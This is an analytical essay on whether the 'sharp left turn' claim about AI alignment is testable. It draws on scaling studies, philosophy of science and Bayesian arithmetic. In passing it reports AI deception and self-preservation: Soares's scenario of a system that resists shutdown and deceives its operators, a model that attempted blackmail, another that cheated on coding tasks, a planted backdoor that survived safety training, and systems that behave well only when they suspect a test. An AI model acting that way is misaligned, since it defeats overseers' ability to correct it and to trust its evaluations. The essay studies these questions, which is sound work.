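# Can the Sharp Left Turn Claim About AI Ever Be Tested?

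## What is the sharp left turn, and why are results from today's models said not to bear on it?

The sharp left turn is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will at some point gain abilities far beyond what they practised in training, and that the methods that had kept them doing what their developers wanted will stop working at about the same time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, coined the name in 2022. Much of the debate since then has been about evidence. Researchers keep running experiments on existing models, some with reassuring results, but defenders of the hypothesis tend to answer that such experiments hardly bear on it.

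*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend, including in situations it did not encounter in training. *Capability* is what the system can do, measured by the difficulty, length or range of the tasks it completes. A *mechanism* is a process that produces a gain in capability, such as training a larger neural network, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks, or AI systems improving other AI systems. A *scaling study* measures some property, here alignment, across models of increasing size that developers built in the same way.

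Suppose a team trains five language models by one recipe, with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It tests each in the same thousand situations, many of them unlike anything in training, and counts how often the model does what the team intended. The scores are 71, 76, 81, 86 and 91 per cent. Each fourfold increase in size adds five points, so the obvious forecast for the next model, four times larger, is 96 per cent.

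Now suppose the next system still has 256 billion parameters, but it runs for months, keeps notes, tests its own ideas and improves as it goes, until it is far more capable than the fifth model. The line gives little reason to expect 96 per cent from this system, because every point on it came from a model that gained its ability through size. Size is a *sampled* mechanism in this experiment, because at least one system in it gained capability that way, while months of self-directed learning is an *unsampled* one.

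Real scaling studies are less tidy, partly because alignment is more than one quantity. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) took seven sizes of the openly released Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how much corrective training each needed to bring a given fault below a fixed rate. He modelled that effort as B = a·N^α, where N is model size, so effort grows more slowly than the model if α is below 1 and faster if α is above 1. He measured an α of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences, such as those for power, wealth or self-preservation, so in both cases larger models needed less correction relative to their size. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed, the estimate was 0.89, with a margin of error too wide to tell whether α is below 1. He also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger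 would set off, and safety training that did not use the trigger failed to remove it at four of five sizes. Canale makes no claim about which pattern holds for the most advanced models.

### What Soares claims

Soares makes his case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in video games and simulated environments. The systems follow objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities start to extend well beyond its training. It still judges situations accurately there, but its learned willingness to let operators switch it off does not carry over. It begins to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators when that helps.

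The sharp left turn is the claim that an AI system's capabilities will generalise so far that it could master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats. On this view, its alignment will not generalise along with them, so methods that worked beforehand will fail. Soares expects this to happen unless researchers solve the underlying technical problem first.

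His main reason is that a developing system is pulled towards good capabilities, while he sees no comparable force pulling its goals towards what its developers want. Very different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, because a simple logical structure underlies them, much as arithmetic underlies every case of pooling apples and sharing them out. He pictures good capabilities as a well into which a system slides from many starting points, but the well leaves open what the system uses its abilities for. He adds that a capable system has a reason to survive whatever its goal, since it cannot pursue the goal once switched off, so growing more capable works against any training to accept shutdown. He also relies partly on an analogy with human evolution, which critics dispute.

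Much of this is a sketch, and Soares says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. One reader commented under the post that even if accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals both have a logical structure, a system might still become superhumanly good at science well before it starts resisting shutdown. The reader compared this to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, though people learned to harness enormous amounts of energy without learning to make piles of matter. The answer depends on how good at science a system can become before it starts resisting shutdown, and the post contains no estimate of that.

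In a footnote, Soares writes that systems before the turn will get better on various alignment measures and that this will build a false sense of security. He therefore expects to see a rising line like the one through the five models. He allows that AI systems might reach the turn by improving themselves, but he has in mind something broader, a level of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He notes that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

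### The unsampled-mechanism objection

Faced with a scaling study in which alignment holds up, a defender of the sharp left turn can quarrel with the measurement. The defender can also accept the measurement and dispute its reach. That second course is the unsampled-mechanism objection:

1. Existing scaling studies vary the size of models and keep the way of building them the same.
2. The decisive gains in capability will come from a different mechanism, one that the studies never included.
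3. A trend within one mechanism does not license a forecast about systems that gained their capability through another.
4. So the trend is weak evidence about alignment in the systems that matter.

This objection goes beyond the usual caution about extrapolating a curve. Canale's results show why that caution is needed. His exponent for risky stated preferences was 0.48 across all model sizes but 0.71 when he excluded those below 3 billion parameters, so a forecast that relied on the small models would have been too optimistic. Testing larger models corrects that kind of error, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the larger models are still made with the same recipe.

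Soares came close to stating the whole argument in a follow-up post, also from 2022, that went through other researchers' plans. He responded to the idea that each step of training makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned by saying he expected "many of the cognitive gains to come from elsewhere", much as a great deal of what modern humans can do resides in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. He did not dispute that capability and alignment are fairly tightly coupled in current systems, but he expected the coupling to break.

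The source of a gain matters because developers align current models largely through gradient descent, the same procedure that made the models capable, and adjust the same internal numbers. Soares argues that if a system gains new abilities outside that procedure, developers may have no quick way to train out the new misbehaviour. This is the best support for the premise that trends do not carry across mechanisms, since it gives a cause for the break. Without it, the premise would rest on general uncertainty about the future, which could be used to dispute almost any forecast.

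Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), calls the missing mechanism autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. They generate ideas, judge which ones are coherent, and build on those, without any fixed end point. Byrnes held that the AI models then open to the public did not combine these abilities to any significant degree. A model might notice its own mistake during a conversation, but it did not permanently learn the correction as a person would. He allowed that unreleased models might already be changing this. His description is specific enough that one can ask whether a given system fits it.

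Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, make this claim more cautiously in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they write that lessons from current language models might stop applying once AIs begin modifying themselves or building their own successors, or sooner, "when a new breakthrough in AI algorithms gives rise to a new breed" of AI that bears little resemblance to present ones. The supplement uses *maybe* and *perhaps* and warns against *confidently* assuming that lessons will transfer, whereas Premise 2 uses *will*. If the decisive gains only might come from a new source, a reassuring trend is still some evidence, in proportion to the chance that they come from a familiar one. Dismissing the trend outright requires the stronger wording, which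 the supplement does not argue for. Thane Ruthenis takes a harder line in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023).

Two recent experiments lend the objection modest support. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within several families, including Qwen3, whose members differ only in size. Safety improved almost linearly up to about 4 billion parameters. Beyond that, extra size was not enough, and the method of alignment training mattered more. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) put six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, through a process in which a model learns repeatedly from signals it generates itself. The tests used harmful prompts and a fixed cue, the word "Excellent". The change in misalignment from each starting model rose with size, from slightly negative in the smallest model to an increase in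 larger ones. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the tests differed and the first study measured the level of safety while the second measured the change in misalignment. Still, the effect of size seems to depend on the process the models go through, so a study of size under one process may be a poor guide to another.

The same two results count against premise 1, however, because the self-distillation team studied a new process across model sizes. The premise is true of many scaling studies but not all, and it becomes a little less accurate each time researchers study a new process in the laboratory.

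*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) draws the kind of inference that the objection would block. It splits the errors of AI models into bias, where a model goes wrong the same way every time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently on each attempt. The longer models reasoned, the larger the share of variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, a trend the team describes as noisy. From results like these, the paper suggests that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Soares fears consistent and competent pursuit of a wrong goal, so the forecast is evidence against his view if it holds. A proponent of the objection would answer that none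 of the systems measured had learned on its own for months, and that such a system might make steadier errors. Several of the models had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the study did cover more than differences in size, and the team warns that bias could come to dominate where developers specify the training goal badly. Still, applying the results to future models remains an extrapolation.

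### A forecast and a rule about evidence

The sharp left turn is a forecast about future systems, and it will prove false if very capable systems arrive and stay aligned. The unsampled-mechanism objection is a rule about which observations bear on that forecast, and it could be sound whether or not the forecast comes true. The two appear together so often that people treat them as one position.

Someone can accept the forecast of a sharp left turn but reject the rule that results from today's models don't bear on it. They might think that a network built like today's will fall into Soares's well once it is large enough. On that view, scaling studies are the right kind of test but haven't yet reached large enough models. Soares's original post doesn't exclude this, since it doesn't specify how the turn would come about.

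The reverse combination is just as coherent. A researcher may think that the decisive systems will come from a mechanism nobody has studied, so the present trend shows little, and also that alignment may well turn out to be easy when they arrive. Canale similarly declines to extend his results to the most advanced models, which commits him to no view about a sharp left turn. Accepting the objection only removes a reason for comfort, so anyone who had lowered their estimate of the danger because of a scaling study should return to roughly the estimate they had before it, and no higher.

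The rule that results from today's models don't bear on the sharp left turn has to apply to discouraging results as well as encouraging ones. The review *Sharp Left Turn*, written in response to Soares's post, complains that readers mistake the claim for an observed trend, when it is really about specific dynamics that could produce a system whose capabilities have generalised more than its alignment. That complaint is fair, but it means that a discouraging trend in today's models doesn't confirm the claim, just as an encouraging one doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not always follow this rule. Earlier on the page that warns about new breeds of AI, they list cases of present misbehaviour, including a model that attempted blackmail in tests and another that cheated on coding tasks, and say the list looks just like what their theory predicts.

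They could reply that a method that fails on weak systems will probably fail on strong ones, whereas success on weak systems is much less informative. That asymmetry is plausible, and engineers routinely rely on it. But applying it here assumes that the unknown mechanism will be no easier to align than the known ones, and premise 3 rules out that kind of forecast too. If some lessons carry over from one mechanism to another, reassuring ones might as well. If none do, neither the blackmail nor the good behaviour is evidence about the new mechanism.

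In a footnote to the 2022 post, Soares imagines a reader asking whether the claim is unfalsifiable. He answers that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects about the problem, and he calls this an inconvenient property of his view. It is a bigger problem for anyone trying to decide whether he is right, because if no result from present models counts, it is unclear whether any result short of the turn itself would.

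## What would the claim have to say to be testable?

The best-known account of testability is falsifiability, which the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) as a way to tell the theories of empirical science from other statements. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one conceivable basic statement, Popper's term for a report of a particular observable event. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable because a report of white ravens in the New York zoo would contradict it, even if no one has ever seen a white raven.

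Popper compares natural laws to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine," so anyone who doubts the law can look for one. By contrast, Popper calls "there are white ravens" a strictly existential statement, because it names no place or time. A single white raven would prove it, but no failed search could refute it, since nobody can search the whole world at all times.

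No observation could disprove the claim that "some day, a new mechanism will make AI systems far more capable and break their alignment." Ten new mechanisms could leave alignment intact and the eleventh could still break it. The only observation that could settle the matter is the sharp left turn itself, which would prove the claim true.

Popper allowed that an existence claim can be useful as part of a larger theory. Chemists inferred from the periodic table that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but they looked for it in vain until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his own theory, which helped them find hafnium. Soares's 2022 post also backs its "some day" with a little theory. It ties the turn to a certain level of ability, so a system that reached that level and stayed aligned would refute his claim. But if a defender answers every reassuring result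 by pointing to a mechanism still to come, only the weaker claim that the turn will happen "some day" remains.

Falsifiability is a poor measure of whether a claim is any good. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2025) points out that nineteenth-century flat-earth theory was easily falsifiable. Its maps put the North Pole at the centre of a disc, so the distance between the southern tips of Africa and South America had to be far greater than on a globe, which sailors could check. Adding a date to a claim about AI likewise makes it easier to check but no more credible.

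Norton also discusses the claim that there is an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen, which fails the test without being foolish. No search could refute it, because nobody could search everywhere. Atomic physics ruled it out anyway by showing that the periodic table already lists every element possible in that region. Evidence can therefore count heavily against an open-ended claim if it supports a theory that rules out what the claim describes. For the sharp left turn, that would have to be a well-tested theory of why alignment carries over from one mechanism to the next, which alignment research doesn't have.

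### Who takes the blame for a failed prediction

A theory predicts very little by itself. To get from Newton's laws to the position of a planet on a given night, an astronomer also needs the planet's earlier position and a list of the other bodies that pull on it. These further premises are auxiliary assumptions. Let H be the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted observation:

1. If H and A are both true, O will occur.
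2. O did not occur.
3. So H and A are not both true.

The argument doesn't show which of the two is false. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Popper accepted the point, writing that a failed prediction counts against the whole set of premises and that investigators often have only their scientific instinct to guide them in choosing which one to change.

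This is how the unsampled-mechanism objection works. The sharp left turn theory predicts that alignment is already slipping in larger models only if we assume that today's larger models resemble the systems in which the turn will happen. If alignment holds up, a defender can drop that assumption and keep the theory.

When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, nineteenth-century astronomers gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that place. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not appear when predicted, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's motion without it.

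The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), he accepts a new version of a theory only if it has "corroborated excess empirical content" over its predecessor or rival. The new version must make predictions that the other does not, and some of them must turn out to be true. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions. The Vulcan hypothesis met only the first, but it was still an honest repair because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes.

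Popper has a similar rule, that an auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. His example of a bad one is the proposal by the physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz that bodies contract as they move, which they introduced to explain why the Michelson-Morley experiment had found no sign of the Earth's motion through space. Popper first wrote that the proposal had no testable consequences. He later admitted this was a mistake and claimed only that it was less testable than Einstein's special relativity, so even he found it hard to tell when an auxiliary hypothesis adds nothing testable.

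By both standards, it matters a great deal whether a defender names the missing mechanism. A defender who says only that the decisive gains will come from some mechanism the studies left out protects the theory from every study of an existing mechanism, without adding any new way for it to fail. Naming autonomous learning, the process that Byrnes describes, gives the same protection but adds a risk, because it would count against the theory if alignment survived autonomous learning when it arrives.

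Soares can partly answer the charge that he rescued his theory after the fact, because he had already forecast a rising line before the turn. But people who think alignment will stay easy expect the same line, so the forecast doesn't meet Lakatos's requirement that a theory predict something its rival doesn't.

### Testing one claim against another

Most forecasts about AI make some results likely and others unlikely without completely ruling any out, so Popper's test of outright contradiction fits them badly. For such cases, Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, restates the problem of whether to blame a theory or its auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. The theory and assumptions together give an observation a certain probability, and the question is how much a surprising result should lower confidence in each.

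Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of science, also holds that testing is contrastive. Scientists test a claim against a particular rival, by finding an observation that is more probable on one than on the other. They may use auxiliary assumptions to work out those probabilities, but only if they have grounds for the assumptions that do not depend on believing either rival. Bayesian reasoning, which treats confidence as a probability and revises it in the light of evidence, also compares rivals. For two claims H₁ and H₂ and an observation O:

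P(H₁ | O) / P(H₂ | O) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂)]

After an observation, the odds between two claims equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each claim. Suppose the two claims are that a sharp left turn will happen and that alignment will keep pace with capability. If good scores in a scaling study have a probability of 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the scores don't change the odds. Now suppose a system learns on its own for months and stays aligned, and that this had a probability of 0.3 under the first claim and 0.9 under the second. The odds on the turn fall to a third of what they were, though this doesn't settle how far a long run of such results could shift them.

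On this approach, a claim is testable when some obtainable observation would be more probable if the claim were false than if it were true. This standard is looser than Popper's because the observation only has to make the claim less likely. Evidence that alignment holds in today's models doesn't meet it alone, because the claim's defenders expected that too.

Critics who count good scores in scaling studies as evidence against the sharp left turn assume that future gains will come through mechanisms like those studied, while defenders who dismiss the scores assume that the mechanisms will be different. Sober's condition on auxiliary assumptions requires each side to have grounds for its assumption other than the conclusion it favours. Such grounds can be found, because researchers can study where AI developers are getting their gains without first deciding whether alignment will hold.

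The philosopher Sebastian Lutz argues in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability* (2010) that Sober's limits on auxiliary assumptions are so weak that almost any theory counts as testable. In a later version, *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (2011), he adds that some of the limits are redundant and others unjustified. His criticism matters for the sharp left turn, which is easy to test if someone is allowed to assume that a small laboratory model behaves like a vastly more capable successor. But most of the dispute is about whether that assumption is true.

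### The argument over MIRI's predictions

In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy aimed at stopping the development of advanced AI, and an online discussion of it became a dispute about whether MIRI's whole argument about human extinction is falsifiable. The sharp left turn is one part of that argument. Matthew Barnett, who studies and forecasts AI progress, wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the probability of extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world pauses, while he put it below 20. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theories "appear unfalsifiable". He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such a sweeping forecast should be able to use it to make some new prediction about the years before, so that others can check the model.

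Yudkowsky answers this kind of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, a reply Barnett called a cop-out. Other participants gave examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Someone who cannot predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be sure that it will win. Barnett agreed that such cases exist, but said chemists can predict where a reaction will end because they have strong evidence and theory about equilibrium, and he had seen no comparable argument about AI. On the chess example, he asked whether people and AI systems would be playing a zero-sum game, and what winning would mean. Another participant thought that someone who can predict the endpoint should also be able to predict at least some of the steps before it. For example,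 an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will be before then.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. In his view, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, which makes the rival just as unfalsifiable. Nobody can therefore argue that a theory is probably false because it is unfalsifiable. He thought MIRI's theories and their more hopeful rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He did think it fair to ask whether *people* avoid committing themselves, as fortune-tellers and pundits do, and he rated MIRI better on this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who work on AI risk. Kokotajlo considers his own views similar to MIRI's but less extreme.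 Barnett did not call them unfalsifiable, however, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

Martin Randall argued in the thread that falsifiability is not symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he will never return, but his not returning tomorrow would not refute the theory that he will return some day. Kokotajlo answered that a believer presumably gives some small probability to tomorrow in particular, and so should become slightly less confident with each day that passes without his return. Randall kept to the ordinary meaning of the word, that a theory is falsifiable if a test can contradict it outright. He then listed predictions implied by the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, including that an AI can get money, be charismatic and cure cancer. He thought they had aged well but that nothing could have falsified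 them. If the AI model Claude had shown no charisma in 2025, it would still be possible that *an* AI can be charismatic, just as failing to find a white raven does not refute Popper's example claim that white ravens exist.

Barnett is right that a confident forecast needs a basis. In the atom example, the basis is the half-life, which physicists know from watching many atoms of the same kind decay, but nobody has watched many AI systems go through a sharp left turn. A lack of early predictions wouldn't show that the catastrophe is unlikely, since a true theory can agree with its rivals for years. But Barnett also based his low estimate on the record of technological progress, which gave him a low starting probability.

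Kokotajlo is right, as the equation above shows, that an observation both sides predicted doesn't change the odds between them. But as Randall insisted, rival claims that fit the evidence equally well can still differ in how much they risk being refuted. A single clear case would refute "no mechanism will ever break alignment", but no single case would refute "some mechanism will, some day". Kokotajlo's answer about the passing days works only for believers who will say how much probability they assign to each stretch of time. If they leave the date entirely open, another uneventful year need not noticeably lower their confidence.

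Another participant in the thread argued that if people at MIRI have grown more confident because of what they observed, then the opposite observations would have made them less confident, so their view was testable all along. One reply was that people can also grow more confident by reasoning alone, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem. That is true, but it does not apply to confidence that rests on test results. Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail attempt in their theory's favour, so they should accept that a clean record in the same tests would have counted against it, at least a little.

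### Four versions of the claim

How easily a claim could be proved wrong depends on its wording. The four versions below use Byrnes's autonomous learning as the mechanism, and their thresholds and dates are invented.

1. Some future mechanism will break alignment.
2. Autonomous learning will break alignment.
3. Autonomous learning will break alignment before AI systems can carry out a year-long research project without help.
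4. By the end of 2028, systems that have learned on their own for three months will score at least 20 points lower on a named test of alignment than they did at the start.

No observation could rule out the claim that "some future mechanism will break alignment", because a defender can always answer that the mechanism has not arrived yet. The claim could still lose credibility if a theory ruled out such a mechanism, as atomic theory rules out an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen. The same could happen if its holders had said how soon they expected the mechanism and that time passed without it, but the claim itself sets no deadline.

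If the claim names autonomous learning as the mechanism, an observation that would refute it is easy to describe. Systems would learn on their own, become far more capable in the process, and still do what their developers intend. Defenders could reply that the systems had not yet gone far enough, or that this was not the mechanism they meant. For example, if a system kept long notes and reread them while its network's weights never changed, people could argue for a long time about whether the notes met Byrnes's standard of permanent learning.

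Popper discusses a similar escape involving lead. Some philosophers had treated lead's melting point as part of its definition, so a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead. No experiment could then show that they had the melting point wrong. Popper's remedy was to identify lead by its atomic structure and then assert that anything with that structure melts at that temperature, whatever people call it. The sharp left turn claim needs the same treatment. If "autonomous learning" means "the kind of learning that breaks alignment", the claim is true by definition and uninformative. Defenders would have to define the mechanism by how it works, and somebody would have to judge whether a given system has it before learning how well aligned the system is. Popper allows people to change a definition openly, but the result is a new theory,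 which they have to test from the beginning.

If the claim names a capability, as in "before AI systems can carry out a year-long research project without help", its defenders can no longer reply that AI has not advanced far enough. A system that learned on its own, finished such a project and stayed aligned would refute the claim. People could still dispute whether the system really worked without help or whether the project was merely routine. Systems might also reach that capability with hardly any autonomous learning and stay aligned, which would make the claim false as worded without testing the mechanism it describes. A careful defender would therefore claim only that if systems reach that capability through autonomous learning, their alignment will have broken by then.

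The version with a test, a margin and a date is an advance prediction. It states beforehand what people will observe, specifically enough that it can fail. It fails if such systems exist by the end of 2028 and their scores have dropped by less than 20 points. If nobody has built one by then, the prediction lapses and gives no evidence for or against the claim. If the prediction fails, defenders can still say that the test did not measure alignment. Popper would count this among the usual ways of saving a theory, but the objection has some merit here. Soares expects a system after the turn to deceive its operators when that helps, and a deceptive system would produce roughly the same high score. So defenders who want to make an advance prediction have to say beforehand which measurement they would trust, preferably one that a system cannot pass by behaving well when it suspects a test.

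Soares and others who hold the broad claim may reasonably decline to endorse the narrow one. Every added detail makes a claim less probable, and someone can coherently be confident that something will break alignment while being unsure what or when. But the narrow claim can then fail without much weakening the broad one. Norton, who credits the logician Carl Hempel with the underlying point, illustrates it with Vulcan. The claim "The planet Vulcan, with this mass and orbit, accounts for the motion of Mercury" was refutable. It implies that *there is some way* for Newton's theory to account for the motion of Mercury, and no number of failed attempts could refute that. Similarly, a defender whose prediction about autonomous learning fails can still claim that "some future mechanism" will break alignment. The failure should reduce their confidence by whatever share rested on autonomous learning,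 but other people can only work out that share if the defender stated it in advance.

### "That was a bug, since fixed"

The rival claim, that alignment will keep pace with capability, seems easier to test. It covers every new system, so in principle a single system that is more capable and less aligned than its predecessor would contradict it. In practice, its defenders too can explain away contrary evidence. When a model attempts blackmail in a test, its developers can call this a bug, retrain the model, and report that the next version no longer does it.

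Treating a fault as a bug is sometimes the right response. Popper did not think that a few stray observations refute a theory, and he asked for an effect that others can reproduce. But if every fault counts as a bug and only the repaired model counts as evidence, the claim becomes "for every fault, developers will eventually find a fix", which is as open-ended as "some future mechanism will break alignment". A fault that developers have not yet repaired would not count against the first claim, just as the absence of such a mechanism so far would not count against the second.

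Lakatos's test also applies to this repair. Calling a fault fixed should imply new predictions that could fail, such as that it will not return in later models or in situations unlike those the developers used for retraining. The behaviour that Canale planted mostly survived safety training, so a team that tested only without the secret trigger would have wrongly declared it fixed. If the same kind of fault keeps appearing in new models, calling it a bug explains less each time.

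The phrase "keep pace" also needs a numerical definition. Suppose a new model misbehaves as often as the old one, once in a thousand tasks, but people now trust it with tasks where one failure does far more damage. Some would say that alignment has kept pace, and others that it has fallen behind. A testable version of the claim might be that, until the end of 2028, every new model from a given company will score at least as high as its predecessor on a named test, which the company runs before it fixes any problems the test finds.

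The most useful test would be one whose result both sides predict. Suppose the imagined system that learns on its own for months scores 91 per cent before it starts. Defenders of the sharp left turn predict a score below 70 after three months, and their opponents predict 85 or more. Both sides agree beforehand that the system's learning counts as autonomous, that nobody will retrain it in the meantime, and how much more capable it must become for the test to count. A score of 60 would then count against the opponents, a score of 90 against the defenders, and a score of 78 slightly against both.

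### Three ways of being untestable

People who call the sharp left turn untestable can mean several things, one of which is that it can't be tested even in principle. Norton's example of such a claim is that a universe existed before the big bang, if the big bang was a true singularity that no trace of an earlier era could have crossed. Unlike that claim, "some future mechanism will break alignment" could be proved by the turn itself, but no experiment could ever refute it, however much laboratory techniques improved.

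Other claims can't be tested yet. For most of its history, atomic theory described things too small for anyone to detect, yet it was true. The claim that autonomous learning will break alignment can't be tested until some system learns autonomously to the required degree. This can change quickly, because someone only has to build such a system, and even one that isn't very capable could provide some evidence.

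A claim may also be testable only at unacceptable risk. If the claim uses Soares's own threshold, mastery of physics, bioengineering and psychology, then someone could test it by building such a system and watching what it does. But if the claim is true, the people watching may be unable to correct the system or switch it off, which is what Kokotajlo means by "too late". Whether a smaller, safer experiment could replace this one is a separate question.

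The strength of the complaint that the claim is unfalsifiable depends on why it can't be tested. A defender who appeals only to "some future mechanism" could make the claim refutable by naming one, and it is fair to press them to do so. If there is no test because nobody has built an autonomous learner yet, that is nobody's fault. And if a direct test would be too dangerous to run, the optimists have the same problem, because only that test could show directly that alignment keeps pace at that level of ability.

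## How far can reassuring results lower the probability of the claim?

Reassuring results from today's models can lower the probability of a sharp left turn, but only to a limit if the studies are all of the same kind. Bayes' rule gives that limit from someone's estimates of two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability they gave the claim before seeing any results. The second, q, is the probability that models like those studied would already show the failure if the claim is true.

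Someone who expects the turn to come from making today's networks larger, with early signs at present sizes, has a q close to 1. Someone who presses the unsampled-mechanism objection has a q close to 0, since on that view researchers are looking in the wrong place. Between them, p and q split the possibilities three ways:

1. A turn is coming, and it would show in the models studied. The probability of this is pq.
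2. A turn is coming, but nothing in the models studied would show it. The probability is p(1 − q).
3. No turn is coming. The probability is 1 − p.

Suppose the claim has probability p = 0.5 and, if it is true, the failure would show in a scaling study with probability q = 0.3. The claim is then true and the failure would show with probability 0.15, the claim is true and the failure would not show with probability 0.35, and the claim is false with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the study has a 0.2 chance of a reassuring result in the first case and a 0.9 chance in each of the other two. The second figure is below 1 because even a well-aligned model can do badly on a poorly designed test. After a reassuring result, Bayes' rule multiplies each case's probability by the chance of that result, which gives 0.03, 0.315 and 0.45, and divides each by their sum, 0.795. The claim is true in the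 first two cases, so its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.345 / 0.795, or about 0.43.

If q were 1, the same study would have lowered the claim's probability from 0.5 to about 0.18. If q were 0, it would not have changed that probability, and by the same arithmetic, misbehaviour in today's models could not have raised it.

### Repeating the same kind of study

Let r be the ratio of the two chances, 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. After n reassuring results the probability of the claim is

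[p(1 − q) + pq·rⁿ] / [p(1 − q) + pq·rⁿ + 1 − p]

Each further result multiplies the term containing r by another 0.22, so that term soon vanishes. A second study brings the claim to 0.417 and a third to 0.413. No number of further studies can bring it below

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + 1 − p]

which is 0.35 / 0.85 here, or about 0.41. This is the residual probability, the part that remains however many reassuring results of the same kind researchers add. Such studies can rule out a turn that would show in the models studied. They can't separate a hidden turn from no turn at all, because a reassuring result is equally likely in both cases, so the ratio between those two stays at 0.35 to 0.5.

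Repeated reassuring results can lower the odds on the claim only to 1 − q times their original value. For a person with a q of 0.3, the objection therefore preserves 70 per cent of the original odds. The table gives the remaining probability for other starting points.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
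| p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The first column is the only one where the objection completely prevents reassuring results from lowering the claim's probability. Someone who began at 80 per cent but thinks a real problem would very probably have shown by now should end up below 30 per cent.

Good results raise the probability of the narrower claim, which says both that a turn is coming and that today's models won't show it. In the example, it rises from 0.35 to about 0.40 after one study, because the study nearly rules out one of the two alternatives, a turn that today's models would show. So defenders who rely more on the unsampled-mechanism objection after a run of good results aren't necessarily reasoning badly. It would be a mistake, though, to switch to the narrower claim after seeing the results and keep the 0.5 they had given the broader one.

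The philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses the same formula in a different debate. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, he asks when the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right. He works out the probability that things of some kind don't exist, given that nobody has found one. It depends on how probable their absence was to begin with and how likely someone would have been to find one if they did exist. Never having seen a pink elephant is some evidence that there are none, and much better evidence if somebody has looked diligently. If we replace the elephants with a sharp left turn and the chance of finding one with q, Dellsén's formula gives the probability that no turn is coming. Subtracting it from 1 gives the residual probability.

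### What the limit assumes

The limit in this calculation depends on assuming that reassuring results are exactly as likely whether or not a hidden turn is coming. If the probability of a reassuring result is instead 0.85 when a hidden turn is coming and 0.9 when none is, the limit disappears. Ten reassuring studies then lower the probability of the claim to about 0.28, and fifty lower it to about 0.04. Soares can accept the assumption of exact equality, since he forecast that measures of alignment would improve before the turn. Defenders who expect even a slight early warning in today's models cannot claim such a limit.

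However, ten published studies rarely provide ten independent results. The studies by Canale and by Hägele and colleagues, *aiXamine*, and the self-distillation study all used Qwen models, so a quirk of that family could affect all four. This overlap makes the claim's probability fall more slowly towards its lower limit, or stop falling before it gets there, but doesn't change that limit.

"No turn is coming" also covers the possibility that alignment might fail slowly and in plain view, which would be bad but not a sharp left turn. If that possibility accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5, a long run of good results eliminates it too, and the probability of the claim settles at 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. The formula therefore gives the lowest probability that one kind of reassuring result can produce, and the probability may settle higher.

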